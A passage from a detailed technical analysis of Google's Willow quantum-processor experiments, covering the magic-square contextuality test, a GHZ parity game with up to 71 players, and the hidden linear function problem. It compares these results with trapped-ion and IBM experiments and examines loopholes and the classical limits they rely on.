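For the preprint, the team drew a random sequence of 180 contexts and randomized the order of the three measurements within each, which made 540 measurements. They ran the sequence 1,000 times, so each of the six contexts came up about 30,000 times. They reset only the helper qubit between measurements, so the other two qubits began each context in the state the previous context had left them in. In theory, row 3 and column 3 leave those two qubits entangled and the other four contexts do not, so the test covered both entangled and unentangled starting states.

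The preprint gives χ = 5.618 ± 0.005, and the published value is 5.590 ± 0.008, both far above 4. Kumar and colleagues also gave the lower value in the abstract of their 2026 American Physical Society talk. The two values differ by about three times their combined uncertainty. As with the game, the score seems to vary between data sets by more than sampling error can explain.

The score is easier to interpret as a success rate. If a share p of contexts gives the right product, the average term in χ is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and all six together give

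χ = 12p − 6.

The published score corresponds to p = 96.6%, meaning Willow got about one context in 29 wrong. The preprint's score corresponds to p = 96.8%. Fixed values can satisfy at most five of the six contexts, or 83.3%.

### An unwanted phase

The helper was a potential source of error on Willow. Reading it out and resetting it requires large changes in its frequency, and the circuit takes time to settle afterwards. While it settles, the helper's |1⟩ part acquires an extra phase relative to its |0⟩ part. The result is stored in the relative phase between these parts until the final Hadamard gate, so an unwanted phase θ gives a wrong result with probability sin²(θ/2). An error of 20 degrees would spoil about 3% of measurements. The size of the effect depends on the control line of the qubit used as the helper.

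Kumar and colleagues compensated with a virtual Z gate, a phase correction, just before the final Hadamard gate in each measurement of a two-qubit product. They tried a range of angles and kept the one that gave the highest χ. This tuning does not undermine the test, because fixed values cannot exceed 4 at any angle. It matters more if engineers want to use χ to compare processors, because the score depends partly on how carefully each team has calibrated its helper qubit.

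### Earlier tests

In *State-independent experimental test of quantum contextuality*, Kirchmair, Zähringer and colleagues (2009) measured the same inequality on two trapped calcium ions. They obtained 5.46 ± 0.04 for an entangled state. To check that the starting state does not matter, they tested ten states, including unentangled ones and an almost completely random mixture, and the scores ranged from 5.23 to 5.46. They also varied the order of the measurements within each context, which gave an average of 5.38. Most of the shortfall came from imperfect gates, especially the entangling gates, and a single run needed up to six of these.

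Kumar and colleagues describe their own result as a record. That is fair for this inequality, at least against the ion experiment, which is the one they compare it with. It is less clear for contextuality tests in general. Leupold, Malinowski and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained state-independent quantum contextual correlations from a single ion*, tested two other inequalities on one calcium ion with three levels, using 13 yes–no measurements. Scores on different inequalities are not directly comparable, but one can ask how far each experiment got from the classical limit towards the quantum value:

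| Experiment | Classical limit | Quantum value | Measured | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, published value | 4 | 6 | 5.590 ± 0.008 | 80% |
| Kirchmair and colleagues, best state | 4 | 6 | 5.46 ± 0.04 | 73% |
| Leupold and colleagues, first inequality | 8 | 8.333 | 8.279 ± 0.004 | 84% |
| Leupold and colleagues, second inequality | 25 | 27.667 | 27.357 ± 0.011 | 88% |

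By this rough measure the single ion did better than Willow. It had the advantage of needing no entangling gates.

The ion experiment also used stricter randomization. Leupold and colleagues made a sequence of 53 million measurements, and a quantum random number generator chose each one only after the previous result was known, to prevent a "hypothetically conspiring ion" from knowing the context in advance. Google's team drew a random sequence once and then repeated it, which a device designed to fake the result could exploit.

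### When measurements disturb one another

A more serious problem affects all tests that measure the same system several times. The limit of 4 holds only if measuring one entry does not change the values of the entries compatible with it. Otherwise, an ordinary object can score 6.

Imagine an object that carries these fixed values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 (ZZ) |
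| Row 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 (XX) |
| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 (YY) |

Every context has the right product except column 3, so χ = 4. Suppose that measuring ZZ flips the value of YY. If the experimenter measures column 3 from top to bottom, YY comes out as −1 and the column has the right product. Row 3 does not include ZZ, so YY is still +1 there and the row also has the right product. If the experimenter uses a fresh copy of the object for each context, every product is right and χ = 6.

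*Compatibility and noncontextuality for sequential measurements* (Gühne, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2009) calls this the compatibility loophole. Repeating measurements can reveal such disturbance. If you measure YY, then ZZ, then YY again, the imaginary object gives +1 for the first YY and −1 for the second. On Willow, such repeats agreed 96.4% of the time, and the remaining 3.6% could include some disturbance of this kind as well as readout errors.

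Gühne and colleagues worked out how much disturbance would invalidate the test. Nobody can directly observe how often measuring A changes the value B would have had, because that would require both measuring B first and not measuring it first. They therefore assume that measuring B, then A, then B again disturbs B at least as much as measuring A alone would. The rate at which the two B results disagree then gives an upper bound on the hidden disturbance, and one can raise the classical limit to allow for it.

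For the full magic square, the correction is large. Each of the six contexts contributes two disturbance terms, each multiplied by four, so the limit rises by 48 times the average disturbance. Even a perfect score of 6 would beat the corrected limit only if the average disturbance were below 2/48, or 4.2%. The threshold is 3.4% for the preprint's score of 5.618 and 3.3% for the published score of 5.590.

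Willow's 3.6% is slightly above both. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to repeats with one or two measurements in between, while Willow's average covers repeats with zero to four. Kumar and colleagues give the agreement rate but do not correct the limit for it. On these figures, their result is too close to the corrected limit to rule out disturbance of this type. It still comes much closer to ruling it out than the 2009 ion experiment did, where two XX results with a ZZ measurement in between disagreed about 8.5% of the time, calculated from the correlation that Budroni and colleagues give.

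Kirchmair and colleagues instead applied the correction to a smaller inequality. Setting five of the nine entries to +1 leaves an inequality with four measurements and a classical limit of 2. Its contexts contain only two measurements each, so the correction is smaller. After subtracting the disturbance terms, they obtained 2.23 ± 0.05, still above the limit. However, this inequality, unlike the full one, requires a suitable starting state.

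However, the correction is valid only if its assumption holds. If measuring ZZ flipped YY only when YY had not yet been measured, repeated YY results would always agree, but the object could still score 6 when YY comes last in column 3. Gühne and colleagues constructed two hidden-variable models that violate all their corrected inequalities. Their two other corrections also require assumptions about the hidden values. One assumes noncontextuality wherever a set of repetition tests would succeed. The other assumes that groups of systems sorted by a hidden value behave like groups an experimenter can prepare.

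*Sequential measurements and the Kochen-Specker arguments* (2023) goes further and disputes the definition of noncontextuality. It argues that noncontextuality never required measurements to leave a system's hidden state unchanged, and presents a model in which measurements change that state while remaining perfectly compatible. If this is right, better repeatability on Willow would not be enough to establish contextuality. But it is hard to see why ordinary hardware noise would change hidden values in just the way needed to imitate quantum theory while leaving no trace in repeated measurements.

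### Two ions of different species

Another reply is to make disturbance physically implausible. *Significant-loophole-free test of Kochen-Specker contextuality using two species of atomic-ions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on an entangled pair of trapped ions, one ytterbium and one barium. The inequality used four measurements, two on each ion, and every context paired a measurement on one ion with a measurement on the other. The two ions responded to different laser wavelengths and had separate detectors. The team estimated that stray laser light affected the score by about one part in a million.

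They measured 2.526 ± 0.016, compared with a classical limit of 2 and a quantum maximum of 2.828. Repeating a measurement gave the same result 98.4% of the time. They considered three ways the remaining imperfections could help a classical model, and the most generous raised the classical limit only to 2.128. Every run produced a result for both ions, so the score did not depend on discarding failed detections.

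In this experiment, each ion's average result was the same, within the statistical uncertainty, whichever measurement the other ion underwent. The data therefore don't support Quanta Magazine's description of the experiment as showing that a measurement on one ion changes the outcome on the other.

Wang and colleagues did not separate the ions far enough to rule out a signal passing between them at the speed of light. They argue that greater distance would not make compatibility perfect, because any experiment has finite data. Their approach needs an entangled state and does not apply to Google's test, where all three measurements in a context act on the same two qubits through the same helper.

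### Spekkens's definition

In 2005, the physicist Robert Spekkens proposed a different definition of contextuality that suits noisy measurements better. Under his definition, if an outcome of one measurement procedure and an outcome of another are equally likely for every possible preparation of the system, a noncontextual model must represent the two outcomes in the same way. The model may assign them probabilities rather than fixed values.

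This is because a noisy measurement can have exactly the same statistics as a perfect one followed by a random error. The model must represent both in the same way, so it must include the randomness. But the derivation of the limit of 4 starts from nine fixed values of +1 or −1. Under Spekkens's definition, one cannot simply assume such values for imperfect measurements like Willow's, and researchers have derived other inequalities for such measurements.

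The definition also applies to preparations. If no measurement can distinguish two ways of preparing a system, a noncontextual model must represent them identically. Even a single qubit can be contextual in Spekkens's sense, although it is too small for the Kochen–Specker theorem. To test this kind of contextuality, Google would have to show that the relevant procedures have matching statistics across a wide range of preparations. The experiment instead compared repeated results on the same qubits, so its score of 5.590 is evidence for contextuality only in Kochen and Specker's sense.

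## The parity game with up to 71 players

Google's third experiment extends the three-player game with X and Y measurements to as many as 71 players, each holding one qubit of a shared GHZ state. Willow beat the classical limit at every size Google tested. This result is weaker than it sounds at the largest sizes, because the classical limit with 71 players is practically 50%, and Google could certify entanglement among all the qubits only for states of up to about 45 qubits.

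### The rules

A referee gives each of N players a bit, 0 or 1, and makes sure that the bits add up to an even number. The players cannot communicate, and each answers with a bit of their own. Writing x₁, x₂ and so on for the questions and y₁, y₂ and so on for the answers, they win if

y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/2 (mod 2).

"Mod 2" means that it only matters whether a number is even or odd. If five players receive 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, half the total is 2, which is even, so their answers must contain an even number of 1s. If they receive 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, half the total is 1, which is odd, so their answers must contain an odd number of 1s. The third player sees a 0 both times, so they cannot tell the two cases apart.

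According to Brassard and colleagues, Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger's original version had four players. Others later reduced it to three, and Mermin introduced the version for any number of players.

### The classical limit

For N players, the best classical winning rate is 1/2 + 1/2^⌈N/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With three players, N/2 = 1.5 rounds up to 2, so the best rate is 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%, matching the table of six prepared answers. Rounding down would incorrectly give 100%.

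The formula follows from a short calculation with complex numbers. As in the other games, classical players can do no better than fix their answers in advance. Write an answer of 0 as +1 and an answer of 1 as −1, and let player j answer a_j to question 0 and b_j to question 1. Now consider the product

(a₁ + i·b₁)(a₂ + i·b₂)…(a_N + i·b_N).

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each combination of questions. Each term is the players' answers multiplied together, times a factor of i for every player who received a 1. The factors of i multiply to +1 if the number of 1s is a multiple of four, and to −1 if it is even but not a multiple of four. These are the signs in the winning rule, so each permitted combination contributes +1 if the plan wins and −1 if it loses. Combinations with an odd number of 1s break the referee's promise and affect only the imaginary part. The real part of the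 product is therefore the number of wins minus the number of losses.

Each factor is 1 + i, 1 − i, −1 + i or −1 − i. It has length √2 and points along a diagonal in the complex plane, so the product has length 2^(N/2). If N is even, the product points along an axis, and its real part can be as large as 2^(N/2). If N is odd, it points along a diagonal, and its real part is at most 2^((N−1)/2). Dividing the maximum real part by the number of permitted combinations, 2^(N−1), gives the largest possible gap between the winning and losing rates, and the formula follows.

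The limit falls to 62.5% for five players, 53.1% for ten and 50.1% for twenty. For 71 players it exceeds one half by 1/2³⁶, or about 1.5 parts in 100 billion.

Kumar and colleagues describe the best classical strategy as random guessing, which is nearly right for large N. Players who guess have exactly a 50% chance of winning each round, but they can do very slightly better. With 71 players, one of the best strategies is for everyone always to answer 0. They then win whenever the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of four, which is true of very slightly more than half of the permitted combinations.

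The classical limit is the same whether researchers average the winning rate over the questions, as Google does, or take the rate on the worst question, as in *On the power of multipartite entanglement for pseudotelepathy* (2026). According to Brassard and colleagues, classical players can spread their losses evenly across the questions by sharing random numbers, as in the magic square game.

### Why players with a GHZ state always win

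Each player holds one qubit of the state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2. Only players who receive a 1 apply an S gate, which leaves |0⟩ unchanged and multiplies |1⟩ by i. All players then apply a Hadamard gate, measure Z and answer with the bit they read.

Each S gate multiplies the |11…1⟩ part of the state by i. If the referee hands out two 1s, that part is multiplied by i·i = −1, and if there are four, by +1. In general, the sign between the two parts is plus when half the referee's total is even and minus when it is odd. The shared state therefore contains the information the players need, which no single player has.

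The Hadamard gates convert this sign into the parity of the players' answers. They turn |00…0⟩ into an equal superposition of all N-bit strings, and |11…1⟩ into the same superposition with a minus sign on every string that has an odd number of 1s. If the sign between the two parts is plus, the strings with an odd number of 1s cancel, and if it is minus, those with an even number cancel, so the answers have the right parity in both cases.

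Take three players who receive 0, 1 and 1. Half the total is 1, so they need an odd number of 1s. The second and third players apply S gates, which turn the state into (|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2. After the Hadamard gates it is

(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩)/2.

The readout gives one of these four strings with equal probability, and all four win.

### Growing the state across the chip

The strategy is the same for 71 players as for three, but the GHZ state is much harder to prepare. Kumar and colleagues started with one qubit in an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and added its neighbours with CNOT gates, each made from a CZ gate and two Hadamard gates. A CNOT gate flips one qubit if another is in |1⟩, so a new qubit that starts in |0⟩ ends up matching the qubit next to it. More CNOT gates then entangle the new qubits with their own neighbours, and the state grows outward across the grid. For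 N qubits, the number of layers of two-qubit gates grows roughly as √N, whereas a chain built one qubit at a time from one end would need N − 1 layers.

The team randomized the order in which neighbours joined, so that a weak spot on the chip would not affect every run in the same way. For each number of players, they used 50 growth patterns and 20 randomly chosen sets of questions, and ran each of the 1,000 combinations 1,000 times. They also applied pulses to idle qubits to protect them from slow disturbances, and used randomly varied but equivalent gates to keep systematic errors from building up.

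The experiment ran a million rounds for each number of players, and Willow's average winning rate stayed above the classical limit throughout. The margin narrowed as players were added, entirely because of hardware errors. With perfect qubits, it would have widened from 25 percentage points for three players to almost 50 for 71. Kumar and colleagues graph the winning rates without printing the values, but their other figures allow a rough estimate.

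### The winning rate and the quality of the state

Physicists usually judge a GHZ state by its fidelity, F. This is the probability that the prepared state would pass a perfect yes–no test for being the GHZ state. It is the average of two quantities that one can measure separately:

F = (F_X + F_Z)/2.

F_Z is the probability that all N qubits give the same result when everyone measures Z. F_Z alone does not prove entanglement, because N coins placed all heads up or all tails up would also match.

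F_X comes from the parity game. Each set of questions tells the players to measure a certain combination of X and Y, and for a perfect GHZ state the product of the results is certain. F_X is the average agreement with these certain values over all permitted question sets, counting +1 for a correct product and −1 for a wrong one. It therefore equals the winning rate minus the losing rate, and the winning rate is

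P = (1 + F_X)/2.

*Playing nonlocal games with phases of quantum matter* (2022), which Kumar and colleagues cite for the classical limit, derives a similar formula for any shared state, in a variant of the game where only some players can receive a 1. The matching coins have F_Z = 1 but F_X = 0, and players who used them would win half of the rounds.

A fidelity above 1/2 certifies that all N qubits are entangled together, rather than in separate groups. Suppose instead that the qubits form two groups with no entanglement between them. Let a₀ and a₁ be the amplitudes for the first group to be all zeros or all ones, and b₀ and b₁ the same for the second. The fidelity is then |a₀b₀ + a₁b₁|²/2. The squared magnitudes of a₀ and a₁ add up to at most 1, as do those of b₀ and b₁, so |a₀b₀ + a₁b₁| is at most 1 and the fidelity is at most 1/2. A fidelity below 1/2 does not show that this kind of entanglement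 is absent, as Hernández, Aseguinolaza and colleagues (2026) stress in *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services*.

Willow's fidelity dropped below 1/2 at 45 qubits. Errors reduce F_X more than F_Z, so at that size F_X must have been below 1/2 and the winning rate below 75%. Based on the published error rates, the winning rate was probably about 70%.

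### Errors at 71 players

Readout is the largest known source of error in this game. One misread bit changes the parity of the answers and turns a win into a loss, while a second one turns it back. If each readout has an error rate ε and everything else is perfect, every player multiplies F_X by 1 − 2ε, which gives

F_X = (1 − 2ε)^N.

Readout errors average 0.7% on Willow's 71-qubit grid, which would multiply the parity's expectation value by 0.986⁷¹, or about 0.37. Readout errors alone would therefore limit the winning rate to about 68%.

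Growing the state takes 70 two-qubit gates. Kumar and colleagues' formulas imply that, at an error rate of 0.3% per gate, these multiply F_X by another 0.8, which lowers the cap to about 65%. Single-qubit gates and the decay of excited qubits lower the cap further. The extra pulses on idle qubits are also gates, so they add errors too. A winning rate of around 60% at 71 players seems likely.

Readout errors lower these scores without damaging the state on the chip, so the state was better than the scores suggest. In their 2026 talk, Kumar and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that certified entanglement would extend to more than 100 qubits if they corrected for these errors. The correction wouldn't help anyone win the game, because it adjusts averages after the experiment and players have to answer in every round.

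According to a formula from Brassard and colleagues, 71 players with an otherwise perfect setup would stay above the classical limit as long as each readout was right at least 85.5% of the time. That allows an error rate of 14.5%, about twenty times Willow's. Three players would need 89.7% accuracy, so by this measure the limit gets easier to beat as the game grows.

### What it takes to beat the limit

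The 71 players can beat the classical limit even if their qubits are entangled only in small groups. Suppose they share 34 Bell pairs and one three-qubit GHZ state, with no entanglement between these 35 groups, and each group follows the usual strategy. If the bits in every group have an even sum, the players are certain to win. Otherwise, at least one group's answers have random parity, and the players win half the time. Their overall winning rate is 1/2 + 1/2³⁵, which exceeds one half by twice as much as the best classical rate does.

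The size of Willow's score is more informative than the fact that it beat the classical limit, because it also restricts how many separate groups the qubits could form. With Google's measurements, qubits in k separate groups can win at most 1/2 + 1/2^k of rounds, which is 75% for two groups, 62.5% for three and 56.25% for four. A score of 60% would therefore rule out a split of the 71 qubits into four or more separate groups, but not into two or three.

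A million rounds cannot distinguish the classical limit for 71 players from 50%. The statistical uncertainty is about 0.05 percentage points, and resolving the difference would take around 10²¹ rounds. In practice, the test at this size is whether Willow does better than coin tossing, and it would pass with any steady bias towards the right parity that is large enough to detect. Kumar and colleagues point out that more rounds increase confidence only if errors do not systematically favour the state with a minus sign, (|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)/√2, which loses every time.

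The choice of questions matters more. The classical limit is an average over all permitted question sets. For 71 players there are 2⁷⁰ of these, and Google sampled 20. Classical players who knew the 20 sets in advance could almost certainly win on all of them. Each player can choose whether to change their answer when they receive a 1, and the group can choose whether its answers have an even or odd sum when everyone receives a 0. That gives them 72 yes–no choices to meet only 20 conditions, one for each question set.

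Luck could also help players who didn't know the questions. If everyone always answered 0, they would win on at least 12 of 20 random question sets, a score of 60% or more, about a quarter of the time. Repeating the same questions would not reveal that the score was due to luck. Google's error bars would not account for this luck either, because they measure how much the score varies between growth patterns after averaging over the questions.

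As with the magic square game, the result depends on trusting the circuit. If the circuit worked as intended, 20 random question sets are a reasonable sample of F_X, and a fixed list of answers is not a realistic explanation. The main remaining risk is an error that affects some combinations of X and Y more than others, which a larger sample would help to detect.

### Larger GHZ states

*Big cats* (Javadi-Abhari, Martiel and colleagues, 2025) reported a certified GHZ state of 120 qubits on an IBM superconducting processor, larger than Willow's and the largest at the time. The previous record was 75 qubits, reported in *Achieving computational gains with quantum error-correction primitives* (Liao, Hartnett and colleagues, 2024). Smaller states have been prepared with trapped ions, as in *LYNX* (2026), and on the nine commercial processors that Hernández and colleagues tested through cloud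 services.

| Experiment | Qubits | Fidelity | Runs discarded | Readout correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | about 45 | about 0.5 | none | no |
| Javadi-Abhari and colleagues | 120 | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 72% | yes |
| *LYNX* | 31 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | none | no |
| Hernández and colleagues, best superconducting chip | 27 | compatible with 0.5 | none | no |

IBM's team reached 120 qubits partly by discarding runs with detected errors. Any two qubits in a GHZ state should give the same result when measured in Z, so the team added eight helper qubits to compare pairs and discarded a run if any pair differed. These checks catch flipped qubits but miss errors in the sign between the two parts of the state. To reduce sign errors, the circuit temporarily disentangled one of the earliest qubits and returned it to |0⟩, where it was well protected, then entangled it again at the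 end.

The 120-qubit fidelity is only two standard errors above 1/2. The same method gave fidelities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.46 for 100 qubits on three IBM chips. On the weakest chip, stricter selection raised the fidelity to 0.68 but discarded 96% of runs.

Players in a parity game could fairly discard a bad state before hearing the questions, but they could not use IBM's readout correction, for the same reason Google's players couldn't. So the 120-qubit state is strong evidence of what the processor can prepare, but its fidelity doesn't translate directly into a winning rate.

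The trapped-ion result can be converted into a win rate because it involved neither selection nor correction. *LYNX* gives 0.59 ± 0.02 for the quantity that corresponds to F_X, so 31 players using that machine would win about 80% of rounds.

Google's figure of 45 is the largest in the table obtained without discarding runs or correcting for readout errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud processors, because Hernández and colleagues deliberately used each provider's default settings, while Google's engineers tuned their own chip. But Hernández and colleagues also counted a size as a pass whenever the data did not rule out a fidelity of 1/2, which favors the cloud processors. Under the stricter rule that the data must show a fidelity above 1/2, only four of the nine processors passed at any size tested.

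Better readout would improve Google's score the most, and some trapped-ion machines already have it. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined error of 0.048% for preparing and measuring a qubit on Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion processor. If that were the only source of error, 71 players would win about 97% of rounds, compared with 68% at Willow's readout error rate.

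## The hidden linear function problem on up to 105 qubits

Google's fourth experiment is the only one that uses all 105 qubits of the larger Willow chip, and the only one in which the limited resource is circuit depth. Willow used four layers of two-qubit gates to solve a problem about matrices, and at the largest size about 60% of its answers were right. A 2018 theorem guarantees that classical circuits of any fixed depth fail at this problem once it is large enough, but 105 qubits is far too few for the theorem to apply. Google therefore compared Willow with a classical limit that its own researchers conjectured, and there are good reasons to doubt that limit.

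### The problem

The input is a matrix A, a square table of 0s and 1s with n rows and n columns. It is symmetric, so the entry in row i and column j, written A_ij, equals A_ji. For any string x of n bits, define

q(x) = xᵀAx = Σ A_ij x_i x_j (mod 4),

where the sum runs over all rows and columns, and "mod 4" means that only the remainder after dividing by 4 counts. In other words, the 1s in x select some rows and the same columns, and q(x) is the sum of the entries where they cross.

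The null-space of A is the set of strings x for which Ax = 0 (mod 2), meaning that the selected columns add up to an even number in every row. On these strings q is much simpler. It is always 0 or 2, because every entry of Ax is even. And if x and y are both in the null-space, then q(x + y) = q(x) + q(y) (mod 4), where x + y is the bit-by-bit sum mod 2. The cross term that would normally spoil this, 2xᵀAy, is a multiple of 4. It follows that at least one string z satisfies

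q(x) = 2z·x (mod 4) for every x in the null-space,

where z·x = z₁x₁ + … + z_n x_n. The task is to find such a z. The function z·x is the hidden linear function.

Kumar and colleagues describe the problem as a version of the older Bernstein–Vazirani problem without its "oracle". In the Bernstein–Vazirani problem, a black box contains a secret n-bit string z and returns z·x (mod 2) for any query x. A quantum computer finds the string with one query, while a classical computer needs n. Such comparisons assume that the solver can't look inside the box. The hidden linear function problem has no box, and the solver sees the whole matrix.

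The two-dimensional version, which Google used, places one qubit on a square grid for each row of the matrix. An off-diagonal entry can be 1 only if its two qubits are neighbours. The input therefore has one bit for each qubit and one for each pair of neighbours.

### Three qubits in a row

A string x is in the null-space of the matrix with rows 110, 101 and 011 if x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ are all even. The three bits must then be equal, so the null-space contains only 000 and 111.

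The string 000 puts no condition on z, since both sides of the equation are 0. The string 111 selects the whole matrix, which contains six 1s, so q(111) = 6 = 2 (mod 4). The equation becomes 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) = 2 (mod 4), which holds when z contains an odd number of 1s. The right answers are therefore 001, 010, 100 and 111. These are also the winning strings in the earlier example round of the three-player parity game.

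In this example, half of all possible strings are right answers. In general, if the null-space contains 2ᵏ strings, one string in 2ᵏ is a right answer. If it contains only the string of all 0s, every string is a right answer.

### The quantum circuit

The circuit has the same gates as the parity game, in a different order:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit, which creates an equal superposition of all n-bit strings.
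2. Apply an S gate to each qubit whose diagonal entry is 1, and a CZ gate to each pair of neighbours whose entry is 1.
3. Apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit again, then measure Z on all of them and read the results as z.

The second step multiplies each string x in the superposition by i^q(x). An S gate contributes a factor of i if its qubit is 1. A CZ gate contributes −1, or i², if both its qubits are 1. This matches the 2 that the pair adds to q, since the entry for two neighbours appears twice in the matrix.

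In the three-qubit example, qubits 1 and 3 get S gates, and CZ gates connect qubit 2 to each of the others. The state is then

(|000⟩ + i|001⟩ + |010⟩ − i|011⟩ + i|100⟩ − |101⟩ − i|110⟩ − |111⟩)/√8.

Each string has the opposite factor to the string with all its bits flipped, so |001⟩ has i and |110⟩ has −i. For each possible output z, the final Hadamard gates flip the sign of the factor for every string x that shares an odd number of 1s with z, then add up all eight factors. If z contains an even number of 1s, the two factors in each pair remain opposite and cancel. If z contains an odd number, they reinforce. The readout can therefore only give one of the four right answers, each with probability 1/4.

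The same cancellation happens for any matrix. Adding a null-space string v to x multiplies the factor by i^q(v), which is +1 or −1, and the terms for x and x + v cancel for every z that violates the condition for v.

The CZ gates need only four layers, however large the grid is. Each qubit has at most four neighbours and can take part in only one CZ gate at a time, so the circuit can apply the gates to horizontal pairs in two layers and to vertical pairs in another two. By contrast, the GHZ states in the parity game needed more layers as they grew.

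### The theorem of 2018

Sergey Bravyi, David Gosset and Robert König introduced the problem in *Quantum advantage with shallow circuits* (2017), which appeared in *Science* the following year. They proved that a quantum circuit of constant depth solves every instance of the two-dimensional problem with certainty, and that classical circuits need a depth that grows with the logarithm of n. For gates with two inputs, the form of the classical bound that Kumar and colleagues use is

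depth ≥ log₂(n)/16,

for circuits that solve the problem with a probability above 7/8. The proof is unconditional, so it does not rely on an unproven belief such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

The classical half of the argument starts from the fact that each output bit of a shallow circuit can depend on only a few input bits. With two-input gates, a bit depends on at most two input bits after one layer, four after two layers, and 2ᵈ after d layers. If d is small, each output bit is therefore computed without using most of the matrix, much as a player answers after seeing only one of the referee's questions. Bravyi, Gosset and König used this limit to derive a contradiction by finding a nonlocal game within the problem.

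Three qubits that are far apart, u, v and w, lie on a closed loop of neighbouring qubits. The qubits are numbered around the loop so that u, v and w are all at even positions. The matrix entries for neighbours along the loop are 1, and all other entries are 0 except the diagonal entries of u, v and w. These three bits are the questions, and they can be chosen in eight ways.

Now let E be the sum of the output bits at even positions. Let L₁ be the sum at the odd positions between u and v, L₂ the sum between v and w, and L₃ the sum between w and u. Working out the null-space shows that a right answer must satisfy these rules, all mod 2:

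| Questions to u, v, w | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| any | L₁ + L₂ + L₃ = 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | E = 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | E + L₁ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | E + L₂ = 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | E + L₃ = 1 |

Suppose that no output bit depends on more than one question, and that the outputs between two of the chosen qubits do not depend on the question to the third. Adding up the last four rules gives 3 on the right-hand side, which is odd. Each question is 1 in exactly two of the four cases, so any effect it has on E occurs twice and cancels. That leaves L₁ + L₂ + L₃ = 1, with each term taken from a different case.

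But L₁ does not depend on the question to w, so it has the same value for the questions 1, 1, 1 as for 1, 1, 0. Likewise, L₂ and L₃ keep their values when the question each does not depend on changes from 0 to 1. The three sums therefore add up to 1 for the questions 1, 1, 1, but the first rule requires a total of 0. A circuit of this kind must fail on at least one of the eight sets of questions, which is why the theorem has a threshold of 7/8.

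The limit on circuit depth replaces the distance used in an ordinary nonlocal game. This avoids the awkward assumption in Google's two games that neighbouring qubits on a chip don't pass information to each other. Information may travel anywhere in the circuit, and the theorem is based on the number of layers it needs to get there.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that every shallow circuit leaves a suitable loop somewhere on the grid. Wires can connect opposite corners, and a single input bit can feed any number of gates, so a few input bits may influence many outputs. The proof must find three qubits and a loop that avoid these influences. It uses loose estimates to do so, which is largely why the proven bound is log₂(n)/16 rather than something closer to log₂(n).

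### Stronger and noisier versions

The counting argument above fails if a single gate can have any number of inputs, because that gate can depend on the whole matrix. *Exponential separation between shallow quantum circuits and unbounded fan-in shallow classical circuits* (2019) extends the theorem to circuits with such gates. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to solve the problem. The proof uses a relaxed version of the parity game in which a single circuit replaces the players. It also gives an average-case bound for a particular distribution of inputs, whereas the 2018 theorem concerns the worst case.

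Both results assume a perfect quantum circuit. On real hardware without error correction, the number of errors grows with the number of qubits, so a large enough constant-depth circuit will fail most of the time. In 2020 Bravyi, Gosset, König and Marco Tomamichel published a version of the theorem for noisy circuits in *Nature Physics*. It uses a different problem, and the quantum circuit has to protect its qubits with an error-correcting code, with gates between neighbours in a three-dimensional arrangement. This version doesn't cover Google's experiment either, because Willow has a flat grid and ran the experiment without error correction.

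### Willow's results

For each size from 9 to 105 qubits, Kumar and colleagues generated 1,000 random matrices, setting each permitted entry to 1 with probability 0.5. They ran each matrix's circuit 100 times and checked every answer against a simulation on an ordinary computer. OKDiario's *Google confirma que su ordenador cuántico gana un juego imposible* reports that, according to Google, nobody had run this algorithm on real hardware at a large scale before.

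On the smallest grids, Willow's success rate was close to 100%, according to TecnoAndroid. It fell below 7/8 at around 35 qubits, and to about 60% at 105. With 1,000 matrices at each size, the statistical uncertainty in the average is at most 1.6 percentage points.

A success rate of 60% is better than it may seem for 105 noisy qubits. If readout errors on the larger chip averaged 0.7% per qubit, as they did on the 71-qubit grid, all 105 bits would be read correctly in only about 48% of runs. Many of these errors leave the answer correct, because flipping one bit of a right answer makes it wrong only if some string in the null-space has a 1 in that position. In the parity game, by contrast, a single misread bit always turned a win into a loss.

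Random guessing would still usually fail. For a qubit with no gates between its two Hadamard gates, the only correct bit is 0, and a random 105-qubit matrix typically has about five such qubits. A random guess gets all five bits right once in 32 tries on average, and it must also satisfy the conditions on the other qubits.

The team also tried matrices with fewer and more 1s, using probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and found similar success rates for a given number of qubits.

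### Where the 50% limit comes from

For 105 qubits, the theorem's formula gives a minimum classical depth of log₂(105)/16, or about 0.4 layers, which is too low to constrain a classical circuit. The minimum reaches one layer at about 65,000 qubits and four layers, the number of CZ layers in the quantum circuit, at 2⁶⁴ qubits, or about 18 billion billion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has no direct bearing on devices of Willow's size.

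They instead conjecture that solving the hidden linear function problem exactly takes at least log₂(s) layers of two-input gates, where s is the number of qubits plus the number of pairs of neighbours. A single output bit that depends on s input bits needs at least that many layers, by the same counting as before. A grid of 105 qubits has at most 189 such pairs, so s is at most 294 and the conjectured minimum is about 8.2 layers.

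To compare this with a quantum processor that sometimes fails, they define an effective depth,

effective depth = 4 / success rate.

A processor with a 50% success rate needs two runs on average to produce a right answer, so a four-layer circuit counts as eight layers. According to the preprint, Willow's effective depth is about six layers at 105 qubits. The 60% success rate in press accounts gives 6.7 layers. Both figures are below the conjectured classical minimum.

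TecnoAndroid instead describes a hypothetical classical limit of 50%, and *Google проверила фундаментальное свойство квантовой механики на процессоре Willow с 105 кубитами* (2026) also emphasises that Willow stayed above 50%. This is presumably the same conjecture in other units, since four layers divided by eight gives 50%. The conversion gives a different limit for each size:

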